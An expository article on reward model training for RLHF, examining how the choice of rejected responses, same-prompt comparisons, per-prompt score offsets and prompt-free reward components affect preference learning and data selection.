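# Rejected responses in reward model training: do same-prompt comparisons improve preference learning?

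## What does a rejected response teach a reward model?

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how well the response answers the prompt. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on preference judgements from people or other AI models, then use the scores to train a language model to give answers people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. RLHF relies on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

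A training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response (many papers write "chosen" and "dispreferred"). The rejected response is usually a second attempt at the same prompt, but developers can also use an answer to a different prompt or a copy of the preferred response with a fault added.

### How developers build and use a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then use that model to generate two answers to each prompt and ask a labeller which is better. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the same fine-tuned network, with an added linear layer that turns the network's final internal representation of the text into a single number.

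A binary preference label records which response was preferred, but not by how much. Anthropic's early work asked labellers to place their preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, training reduced each answer to a binary signal. In another common method, annotators rate several responses to a prompt, and the developer pairs the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset. The rejected response gets the same label whether it is nearly as good as the preferred one or very poor.

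A trained reward model has several uses. The simplest is best-of-N, where we sample N responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, and only the order of scores within one prompt matters. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective also penalizes the language model for drifting from the starting model, partly because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

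The remaining use of a reward model is to label pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the language model as an implicit reward model, whose score for a response depends on how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model, and it widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Developers who already have a reward model can use it to score several sampled responses, then give DPO a high-scoring one as preferred and a low-scoring one as rejected. Somebody then has to choose rejected responses twice, once to train the reward model and once to train the language model.

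Some reward models read a prompt and two responses together and judge which response is better. Developers often prompt a general-purpose language model to do this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the general form as a function that takes two prompt-response pairs and returns plus or minus one. Such a model can compare the responses line by line, which helps when they differ in one small place. But it doesn't score each response on its own, so picking the best of 16 takes a series of comparisons, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will pick the same response when their order is swapped. The usual training loss applies to models that score one response at a time.

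### The Bradley-Terry loss

That loss comes from the statistics of games. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each player has a positive strength, and the probability that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. Now put responses in place of players and let the reward $r$ be the logarithm of strength. The probability that the preferred response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ on prompt $x$ becomes

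$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Here $d$ is the reward gap and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Hamilton and colleagues collect many separate justifications for this formula. One of the more intuitive is based on the requirement that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. This means that reward gaps add up. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's, then A's is 3 higher than C's, even if no annotator compared A with C.

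Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which human judgements would follow the formula: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that RLHF applies the formula to unusually sparse data. In the Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from competing language models, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, which is plenty for estimating each model's strength. In reward model training, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. No method could estimate its strength from that alone, so the network has to use features that the response shares with thousands of others. The choice of rejected response therefore matters a great deal, because features common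 to both responses tend to cancel in the subtraction, so the network can learn only from the features that differ.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d).$$

The gradient of this loss, the direction and size of the correction that a pair calls for, is

$$\nabla L = -\,(1-\sigma(d))\;\nabla\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

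A gradient descent step raises the preferred response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The gradient is scaled by one minus the predicted probability of the correct label.

Before the model can tell the two responses apart, the gap is 0, and the probability and the weight are both 0.5. At a gap of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the weight is 0.27. At a gap of 5, the probability is 0.993 and the weight is only 0.007, so it would take about forty such pairs to change the model as much as one pair with a gap of 1, other things being equal. A rejected response that the model can easily tell is worse therefore soon teaches it almost nothing, though it still takes up a place in the dataset and requires computation to process.

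The same weight magnifies the harm from wrong labels. If the model has a gap of 5 in favour of the better response and an annotator chooses the other one by mistake, the weight on that pair is 0.993, roughly 150 times what it would have been with the correct label. When annotators genuinely disagree, the opposing pushes balance at a gap that reflects how they are split. If 73 of every 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, then at a gap of 1, 73 labels widen the gap with weight 0.27 and 27 labels narrow it with weight 0.73, so the two effects cancel. With unanimous labels, nothing balances the push, and the gap keeps growing, ever more slowly.

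DPO has a weight of the same form, but with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of their method without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

Besides the weight, the gradient depends on how differently the network represents the two responses, a factor that Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) study in *When Distance Distracts*. In the final linear layer, the size of the update equals the weight times the distance between the two representations, and they derive an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network. Two responses with nearly identical representations therefore produce a small update even when the model ranks them incorrectly. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, they measured larger gradients for pairs whose representations were further apart. In one of their examples, the representations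 of a refusal of a harmful request and a response that complies are far apart, while in another, those of correct code and code with one logical error are almost the same. To correct for this, they divide each pair's contribution by its distance, relative to a running average, which improved results by over 5% on a benchmark's reasoning pairs.

A reward model can learn little from a rejected response, either because the response is so bad that the model already ranks it below the preferred one, or because the two are so similar that the correction is small.

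### Four comparisons on one prompt

Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. GPT-4.5-Preview answered with a poem that opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The illustrative pairings below use that poem as the preferred response and add, for contrast, a hypothetical second prompt that asks how to remove limescale from a kettle.

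| Comparison | Preferred side | Rejected side | What the score has to pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary same-prompt pair | Goldfish prompt, with the g poem | Goldfish prompt, with a second sampled poem that keeps the rule but rhymes clumsily | Whatever swayed the annotator: here the rhymes, in the next pair perhaps a broken rule |
| Edited negative | Goldfish prompt, with the g poem | Goldfish prompt, with the same poem after "Golden" has become "Bright" | The first letter of one sentence, together with the constraint in the prompt |
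| Mismatched negative | Goldfish prompt, with the g poem | Goldfish prompt, with competent instructions for descaling a kettle | That the text has nothing to do with a goldfish |
| Cross-prompt comparison | Goldfish prompt, with the g poem | Kettle prompt, with instructions that forget to mention rinsing | How well each response does its own job, on a scale common to poems and household advice |

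Mismatched negatives and cross-prompt comparisons are often confused because both bring in a second prompt, but they differ in which prompt is paired with the kettle instructions. For a mismatched negative, the loss contains the reward of the instructions as an answer to the goldfish prompt. Even excellent kettle instructions are a terrible answer to that prompt, so no annotator is needed, and the model learns to recognise relevance but not what makes kettle advice good. For a cross-prompt comparison, the loss contains the reward of the instructions as an answer to the kettle prompt. An annotator has to judge this comparison, and might well prefer excellent instructions to a mediocre poem. These judgements can help the model learn what makes kettle advice good, provided annotators can make sense of the question.

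The effect of an ordinary same-prompt pair is the hardest to predict. Two samples from one model differ in dozens of ways, such as rhyme, length, imagery and whether they follow the rule, and the label doesn't show which difference decided the preference. The edited negative removes that ambiguity but covers only one fault, and it is the sort of near-copy for which Xie and colleagues would predict a weak update. The kettle text, a paragraph on limescale, is easy to tell from a poem about a goldfish, so the gap probably widens within a few steps and the pair's weight falls towards zero.

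Examples in real datasets can fit more than one of these categories, as the goldfish example does. Lambert gets the rejected response by giving the language model the prompt again without the constraint, and then files both poems under the full prompt. The second poem is a mismatched negative in origin, because the model wrote it for a different prompt. But it works more like an edited negative, since the two prompts differ by a single sentence and the pair is supposed to isolate the letter rule. The isolation is imperfect because, as Lambert remarks, the unconstrained poem was also of lower quality, so a reward model could order the pair correctly on general polish without learning the rule about the letter g. Polish would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the label is meant to measure.

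### Better than what?

Lambert points out that a preferred response is better than the alternative but often not correct in any absolute sense. Likewise, a rejected response is often worse than the preferred one without being wrong. Both responses in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and a reward model can still learn from them if the label is sound. It learns the difference between the two, so what it learns depends on the rejected response as well as the preferred one.

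The claim "same-prompt rejected responses improve preference learning" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify the alternative. It is easy to improve on kettle instructions under the goldfish prompt. The claim that same-prompt comparisons are better than cross-prompt comparisons, with the same number of human judgements, is much more contentious. Sun and colleagues deny it on theoretical grounds, finding "no inherent advantages" in keeping comparisons within one prompt. Same-prompt responses also vary in what they teach, since an edited poem and a freshly sampled one both answer the goldfish prompt but teach different things. An experiment that compares same-prompt pairs with one alternative provides little evidence about the others.

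Improvement in preference learning is usually measured on a benchmark of held-out pairs. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts from chat, reasoning and safety, each with one preferred and one rejected response, and measures how often a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), also measures accuracy but uses new human-written prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

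Tests like *RewardBench* consist of same-prompt pairs, so they measure within-prompt accuracy, the share of those pairs that the model orders correctly. Training on same-prompt pairs prepares a model for exactly this task. Within-prompt accuracy doesn't measure whether the model scores a fine poem above careless kettle advice, because those responses answer different prompts. It is also unaffected by a prompt offset, an equal amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt. Neither limitation matters for best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt. But a developer who wants to discard responses below a single quality threshold for every prompt needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which within-prompt accuracy doesn't measure.

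## What can same-prompt pairs determine, and what do they leave open?

Comparing two responses to the same prompt rules out explanations that apply equally to both. If the goldfish prompt is hard, it is equally hard for both poems, and an annotator who dislikes poetry dislikes it in both, so neither fact can explain why one poem won. Agronomists similarly test two fertilisers on neighbouring strips of one field so that soil and weather can't account for the difference in yield.

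A linear reward makes the argument exact. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x,y) = a^\top u(x) + b^\top v(x,y).$$

Here $u(x)$ lists features of the prompt alone, such as its length or topic, and $v(x,y)$ lists features of the response, including ones that depend on the prompt, such as whether a poem follows the rule about the letter g. The vectors $a$ and $b$ hold the weights. The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt is

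$$d = b^\top\big[v(x,y_w) - v(x,y_l)\big],$$

and the prompt term has gone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that training then amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. The data can identify only those directions of the weights that change a difference.

We can describe each poem by three response features: whether it mentions a goldfish, whether every sentence starts with g, and whether it rhymes cleanly. The preferred poem has all three (1, 1, 1) and the clumsy one lacks only the rhyme (1, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 0, 1), so this label can change only the weight on rhyme. Mentioning a goldfish cancels because both poems do it, even though it is a property of the response. A competent language model nearly always stays on topic, so ordinary same-prompt pairs contain few examples from which to learn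 that being off topic is bad.

A weight learned by comparing responses to one prompt also applies to other prompts. If clean rhymes win in thousands of poetry pairs, the model will also score a well-rhymed poem above a badly rhymed one on a different subject. Same-prompt training can therefore produce scores that are comparable across prompts if quality depends on features that vary within prompts, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

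### One unknown constant per prompt

Now add to the reward any function $c$ of the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The reward functions $r$ and $r'$, which differ only by the prompt offset $c(x)$, give the same reward gap between any two responses to the same prompt. The offset therefore changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor within-prompt accuracy, and same-prompt comparisons cannot determine it, even with more data or perfect labels.

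The Chatbot Arena has a much milder version of this problem. Matches there connect the language models to one another, so enough matches determine every model's strength up to a single constant, as Sun and colleagues note. Same-prompt pairs never connect responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a set of kettle instructions, so a dataset of 10,000 prompts has 10,000 separate groups of comparisons, each with its own free constant.

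Suppose a reward model scores two goldfish poems 2 and 1, and two sets of kettle instructions 5 and 4. Subtracting 5 from both kettle scores changes them to 0 and -1.

| Response | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Better goldfish poem | 2 | 2 |
| Weaker goldfish poem | 1 | 1 |
| Better kettle instructions | 5 | 0 |
| Weaker kettle instructions | 4 | −1 |

Both gaps are still 1, so the predicted probability that the better response wins is still 0.73 in each pair. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses gets both sets of kettle instructions under the original scores and both poems after the shift. The developer can't tell from the training data which selection is right.

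### When the offset matters

As with best-of-N, the offset is harmless when a developer uses one reward model to compare two language models on the same prompts.

The optimum of reinforcement learning is also unaffected, if the objective includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta$ as the strength of that penalty (a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are), the best language model is

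$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so this factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues use this result to justify DPO. Since all rewards that differ by a function of the prompt lead to the same language model, recovering any one of them is enough.

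Two reward models that agree on every ranking can still train different language models, because the size of the gaps between scores matters. Suppose the starting model writes only the two sets of kettle instructions, each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal model then writes the better set 73% of the time, with or without the shift. Doubling the scores to 10 and 8 preserves the ranking but raises that share to 88%. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) separately note that comparisons in RLHF leave open the offset, which doesn't affect the optimum, and that the scale of the reward does affect it.

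In practice, training only approximates the optimum, and an offset can interfere with it. If the two kettle responses have raw scores of 5 and 4, a simple policy-gradient method makes each more likely when it samples it, and the difference between them shows only when averaged over many samples. Many algorithms avoid this by subtracting the average score of the responses to that prompt, which leaves advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 whatever the offset. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier RLHF work normalised rewards to average zero on each prompt to reduce variance.

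Normalising over a whole batch doesn't have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues mention reward whitening as a practice where prompt shifts matter. Whitening typically subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. In the example, the four original scores have a standard deviation of 1.58, so each within-prompt gap of 1 becomes 0.63. After the shift, the standard deviation is 1.12 and the gap becomes 0.89. The shift, which no preference label determined, has therefore changed the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

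The clearest harm is in data selection. Developers often score a large collection of responses to many prompts and keep the top fraction, or everything above a fixed score, for further training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests this decision by scoring a pool of responses, keeping the top 30%, and averaging the human ratings of those kept. It also tests whether a threshold set on one dataset works on another. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, kept 26 to 35% of the other half. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46 to 60% for five of six reward models. Some of that rise may reflect better responses, because different language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, but a developer who expected to keep 30% would get a very different dataset.

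### Are the offsets of real reward models arbitrary?

The algebra permits any offset, but a trained network won't necessarily produce random ones, because it computes every score with the same weights.

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the average reward on a prompt can be predicted from the prompt alone. They took 4,000 prompts in equal parts from chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores. They then used a linear model on an off-the-shelf numerical representation of the prompt to predict those averages for unseen prompts. For one reward model, the linear model explained between 46% and 59% of the variance, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within mathematics alone it explained only 19%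 to 34%, so part of its accuracy across all prompts came from distinguishing the categories.

That is far more regularity than arbitrary constants would show. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that using one scale for all prompts may be easiest for a network trained on many prompts with few responses each, or that some responses, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a related point about preference strength, which is that the smoothness of neural networks helps explain why reward gaps stay finite and informative even though each training pair carries only one yes-or-no label.

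A reward model's offset for a prompt can be predictable and still be wrong. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that all 17 released models they scored gave lower average rewards to responses on the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings barely differed between the halves. They also found that differences between prompts accounted for 0.34 to 0.64 of the variation in HelpSteer2 scores for six widely used reward models, compared with about zero for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, scores again varied more between prompts than ratings did, though the human share was 0.26 and rises to between 0.32 and 0.55 after a correction for noise in the ratings.

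So the offsets contain both information and bias, and a developer has to decide whether to remove them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed them by reference centering. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve extra responses with two small language models, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and subtracted that average from the scores of the four human-rated responses. Centering can't change the order of responses within a prompt, but if the offsets were mostly noise, centering should have improved the selection.

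Centering made the selection worse for all six models. Random selection would have kept responses with an average rating of 2.83. Selecting by raw scores gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, and centering lowered these by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where centering removed about three-quarters of the advantage over random selection. Half of that model's selected responses changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. For two closed models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prompted to act as judges, centering lowered the average by 0.10 points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 0.22 points (Claude Haiku 5.5).

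Three of the six reward models were trained on pairwise preferences and the other three on ratings of single responses. The pairwise models lost 0.15 to 0.33 points under centering, and the others lost 0.07 to 0.15. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result shows that pairwise training can leave a model with useful information about the general level of a prompt's responses, even though the pairwise loss does not require it.

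Centering probably hurts because responses to some prompts are better than responses to others. It moved selections away from the prompts with the best-rated candidates and towards those with the worst. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that perfectly choosing how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing each model's ordering, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 rating points to the raw selections. Correcting the order as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. For this task, the models already ordered responses to the same prompt almost well enough, and most of the remaining error was in how the selections were divided between prompts.

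Two other datasets gave similar results, with one exception. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, centering reduced compliance among the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it reduced coverage of the important content for five of the six models, clearly for four of them, and made no measurable difference for ArmoRM. On HelpSteer, a more careful correction that gave separate weights to the reference average and a response's distance from it also showed no clear improvement over raw scores.

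These results suggest some caution about filtering with DPO's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues write the full reward as that implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the denominator of the formula for $\pi^*$. The extra term is a kind of average of the rewards of the starting model's responses, weighted towards the highest. Leaving it out resembles reference centering and would probably harm selection across prompts in a similar way, though it doesn't change the language model that DPO trains.

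### Training the offset

If raw offsets help, better ones might help more. A reward model that trains on ratings instead of pairs has a loss that depends on them. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the score of response $j$ minus its human rating. The average squared error splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

where $\bar e$, $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ are the prompt's average error, score and rating. The first term depends only on differences between responses to the prompt, so an offset can't affect it. The offset enters only through the squared distance between the average score and the average rating.

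Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to design a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version used the correct average rating for each prompt. Another used averages shuffled between prompts, so the loss still contained a target for the average, but an uninformative one. The third left out the average and trained only on differences between responses to the same prompt. All three versions had the same starting model, data order and number of updates. They repeated each version with five random seeds, then tested the models on 1,123 unseen prompts, again keeping 30% of the responses.

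| Model size | Prompt averages in training | Mean rating of kept responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7B | Shuffled | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7B | Omitted | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6B | Shuffled | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6B | Omitted | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At 1.7B, the responses selected by models with correct averages were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by models without averages, with an interval of 0.072 to 0.160. Random selection would have scored 2.850, and correct averages increased the gain over that score by nearly a third. The difference was positive for every seed at both sizes. Yet the models without averages had higher within-prompt accuracy, 0.761 against 0.753, so a developer who chose between them on a benchmark of same-prompt pairs would have picked the worse model for filtering data.

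The difference in accuracy is small, and it reversed in a companion experiment on 6,667 HelpSteer2 preference pairs. There, the 1.7B models with correct averages had an accuracy of 0.681, compared with 0.650 without them, and the responses they selected were rated 0.060 points higher. So the evidence doesn't show that leaving out prompt averages reliably improves how a model orders responses to the same prompt.

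The companion experiment also included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Its models selected responses with an average rating of 3.042, which is 0.180 points below the result for models with correct averages. The undetermined offset doesn't explain the whole difference, because the models without averages reached 3.162 and their loss doesn't constrain the offset either. About two-thirds of the gap is therefore between two losses that both leave the offset undetermined. Bradley-Terry training used only the direction of each preference, while the other loss used the size of the difference in ratings, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned Bradley-Terry separately. Adding the rating difference to the Bradley-Terry loss raised its result only to 3.072, so the finer labels alone don't explain the gap.

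In a comparison on the same pool, a within-prompt test revealed little of the difference between the models with correct averages and the Bradley-Terry models. When the task was to choose the best of four responses to each prompt, the models with correct averages won by 0.016 rating points, with an interval that included zero. When the task was to choose the top 30% across prompts, they won by 0.180 points.

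Better offsets explain at most part of the effect of correct averages. Reference centering cancels any offset, so an advantage that survives it must come from the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had lost the weights of some of the pair-trained models and retrained them for this check. Models with correct averages led those without averages by 0.042 points on raw scores and by 0.060 after centering. Their lead over models with shuffled averages fell from 0.103 to 0.030 after centering, and the interval for the smaller lead included zero. Shuffled averages seem to have harmed the offsets, and leaving averages out seems to have harmed something else, perhaps the size of the gaps.

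Nobody has yet shown that the better selections lead to better language models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered training data by raw and by centered scores, which produced very different datasets, and ran DPO on each. The resulting models won 50 to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, and the AI judges didn't favor either over the other. The judges often reversed their verdicts when the order of the responses changed, so the test couldn't have detected a modest benefit.

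### Labels for single responses

A developer can constrain the offset without a full set of expert ratings. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from users' next messages in real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these messages by how satisfied the user seemed, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Removing unclear cases left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that a response's label exceeds 1, exceeds 2 and exceeds 3, then adds these probabilities to 1 to get a score. It trains without pairs, and because all the labels share one scale, shifting all the scores for one prompt would make the predictions worse.

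Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 held-out responses that users had accepted or rejected. They measured how often an accepted response scores above a rejected one when the two may come from different conversations. WildReward did clearly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs. The test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from the same collection of conversations as its training data and were produced by much the same procedure. On HelpSteer, where WildReward lacks that advantage, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that its top 30% had an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six standard models. A loss that constrains the offset helps only to the extent that the labels match the standard a developer wants to select by.

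WildReward also shows that a model can learn to rank responses to the same prompt without training on same-prompt pairs. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional models in Peng and colleagues' comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a more attractively presented wrong one, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight.

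Labels of this kind can also supplement preference pairs instead of replacing them. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts both a mean reward and an uncertainty for each response, but preference pairs alone can't determine either one. Adding two labels for single responses, each recording whether the quality exceeds a set level, makes both identifiable in theory. Cross-prompt comparisons can also link the reward scales of different prompts, since a judgement between a poem and kettle instructions depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets.

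## Does a reward model trained on same-prompt pairs use the prompt?

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes whatever depends on the prompt alone, but a reward model still needs the prompt to judge how well each response fits it. In the goldfish example, a reader can tell that a poem rhymes cleanly without seeing the prompt. The reader can also see that every sentence starts with g, but this is a merit only because the prompt required it. If the user had asked for a natural-sounding poem, the same pattern might count against the poem.

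Training on same-prompt pairs doesn't force a network to make this distinction, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains. There are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so each pair of responses typically appears with only one prompt. If the two goldfish poems appeared again with the label reversed, under a prompt that forbade the letter g, a network that used only the poems would get one of the two examples wrong. Without such reversals, the network can lower the loss on every pair while ignoring the prompt.

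### When quality and a shortcut always agree

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) state this worry as an identification problem. Let $S$ measure how much better the first response meets the needs of the prompt than the second does, and let $A$ measure a difference visible in the responses alone, such as length or bold type. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data can't always show whether annotators' preferences depend only on $S$ or also on $A$.

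Their proof uses an extreme case. Leaving out random errors, suppose the first response wins with probability $\sigma(b_s S + b_a A + \alpha)$, and that quality and the shortcut are perfectly correlated, so $A = kS + m$ for some positive $k$. If annotators ignore the shortcut, $b_a$ is 0. But we can rewrite the expression inside the logistic function as

$$b_s S + \alpha = (b_s - k)\,S + A + (\alpha - m).$$

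The shortcut has a weight of 0 on the left and 1 on the right, but both sides give the same probability for every pair, so more data of the same kind can't help. For instance, if $b_s$ and $k$ are both 2, the right side gives quality a weight of 0, and a model that only measures length predicts the annotators' choices exactly as well as one that only measures quality. The length model would also do just as well on held-out pairs from the same source, but it would fail when the longer answer was worse.

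Real data is rarely this extreme, and the proposition is only that the hypotheses are "not always distinguishable". In a milder example from Liu and colleagues, 80% of the winning responses are longer, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The other 20% of pairs are evidence against this shortcut. If a model can use only which response is longer, its Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when it scores the longer one 1.39 higher. At that gap each exception still has a weight of 0.8, so training still pushes the model strongly to learn something else, but that could be another shortcut that fits the exceptions.

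Liu and colleagues treat everything that depends only on the responses as an artifact that an ideal reward model would ignore. That seems too strict. Garbled grammar makes an answer worse under almost any prompt, and a reward model is right to penalise it whatever the user asked. A preference that ignores the prompt is a problem when it overrides the user's request, as when a model scores the longer answer higher although the user asked for one sentence.

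### What happens to the reward gap under another prompt

Mao and colleagues tested how much a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, relies on the prompt. They took preference pairs from two datasets used to train the model and calculated the reward gap between the two responses in each pair, first with the correct prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps with random prompts centred on the original values, so the responses largely determined the gap.

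The published test covers only this model and only pairs it had trained on, so it may have partly memorised the winners. The right answer is also unclear. If we put both goldfish poems under the kettle prompt, neither answers it, and an annotator would probably call it a tie. A reward model that still prefers the better poem by the same margin has ignored the prompt, but this would rarely matter because a language model asked about limescale won't write either poem. Ignoring the prompt is harmful when the new prompt should reverse the order, which random prompts seldom do.

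### Separating the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues measure how much of a reward gap depends on the responses alone. They write the reward as the sum of a prompt-free reward, which stays the same for a given response whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related reward, which can change with the prompt. The reward gap is then the sum of a prompt-free gap and a prompt-related gap.

Averaging a response's score over many prompts can give a misleading estimate of its prompt-free reward, as an example from Mao and colleagues shows. On 0.1% of prompts, the first response scores a million and the second scores 0. On all other prompts, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The average scores are about 1,000 and 1, which makes the first response look far better, although the model prefers the second on 99.9% of prompts. Averaging preference probabilities avoids this problem because a probability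 can't exceed 1, however large the difference in scores.

Their prompt-free gap $g$ for a pair of responses is therefore the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(d(x) - g)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $d(x)$ is the reward gap when both responses appear under prompt $x$, and the average runs over prompts that could have produced them. After we subtract $g$ from every gap, the model prefers each response half the time on average. Whatever preference remains under a particular prompt, $d(x) - g$, is the prompt-related gap.

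Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require the preference label implied by the prompt-related part to carry no information about the model's average preference between the responses. A label that never varied would meet this requirement, so they also require the label to be as uncertain as possible. They prove that the equation above gives a solution.

The left side of the equation falls steadily as $g$ rises, so a binary search can find the answer without training another model. Suppose a pair has a gap of 10 under its own prompt and 0 under two others, all three prompts count equally, and gaps can range only from -10 to 10. The search starts at the midpoint, $g = 0$, where the average probability is 0.67. This is above one half, so $g$ must be higher. At $g = 5$ the average is 0.34, so $g$ must be lower. The average is still below one half at 2.5 (0.38)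 and 1.25 (0.48), and the search eventually converges on 1.10. The ordinary average of the three gaps is 3.33. The method therefore splits the original gap of 10 into 1.10 from the responses alone and 8.90 from their fit with the prompt.

The result depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, a prompt's weight should reflect how likely it was to produce the two responses. Developers who have the language model that wrote the responses can calculate this likelihood from the model's probabilities. When that model is unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the remaining weight equally among the other sampled prompts.

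A language model would almost never write a goldfish poem in reply to a question about limescale, so accurate weights would often put nearly everything on the original prompt. But when $p$ is 1, the equation gives $g = d$, and the method classes the whole gap as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic estimate, since no other prompt is available to show that the preference depends on this one. The method therefore still faces the problem that motivated it, because if a pair of responses belongs to only one prompt, the data can't show how much of the preference is due to that prompt. A lower $p$ gives a more informative split, but it relies on the reward model's scores for combinations that nobody has labelled.

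### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on at each step. They favour pairs whose prompt-free gap is small or negative. A negative gap means the model would score the rejected response higher based on the responses alone.

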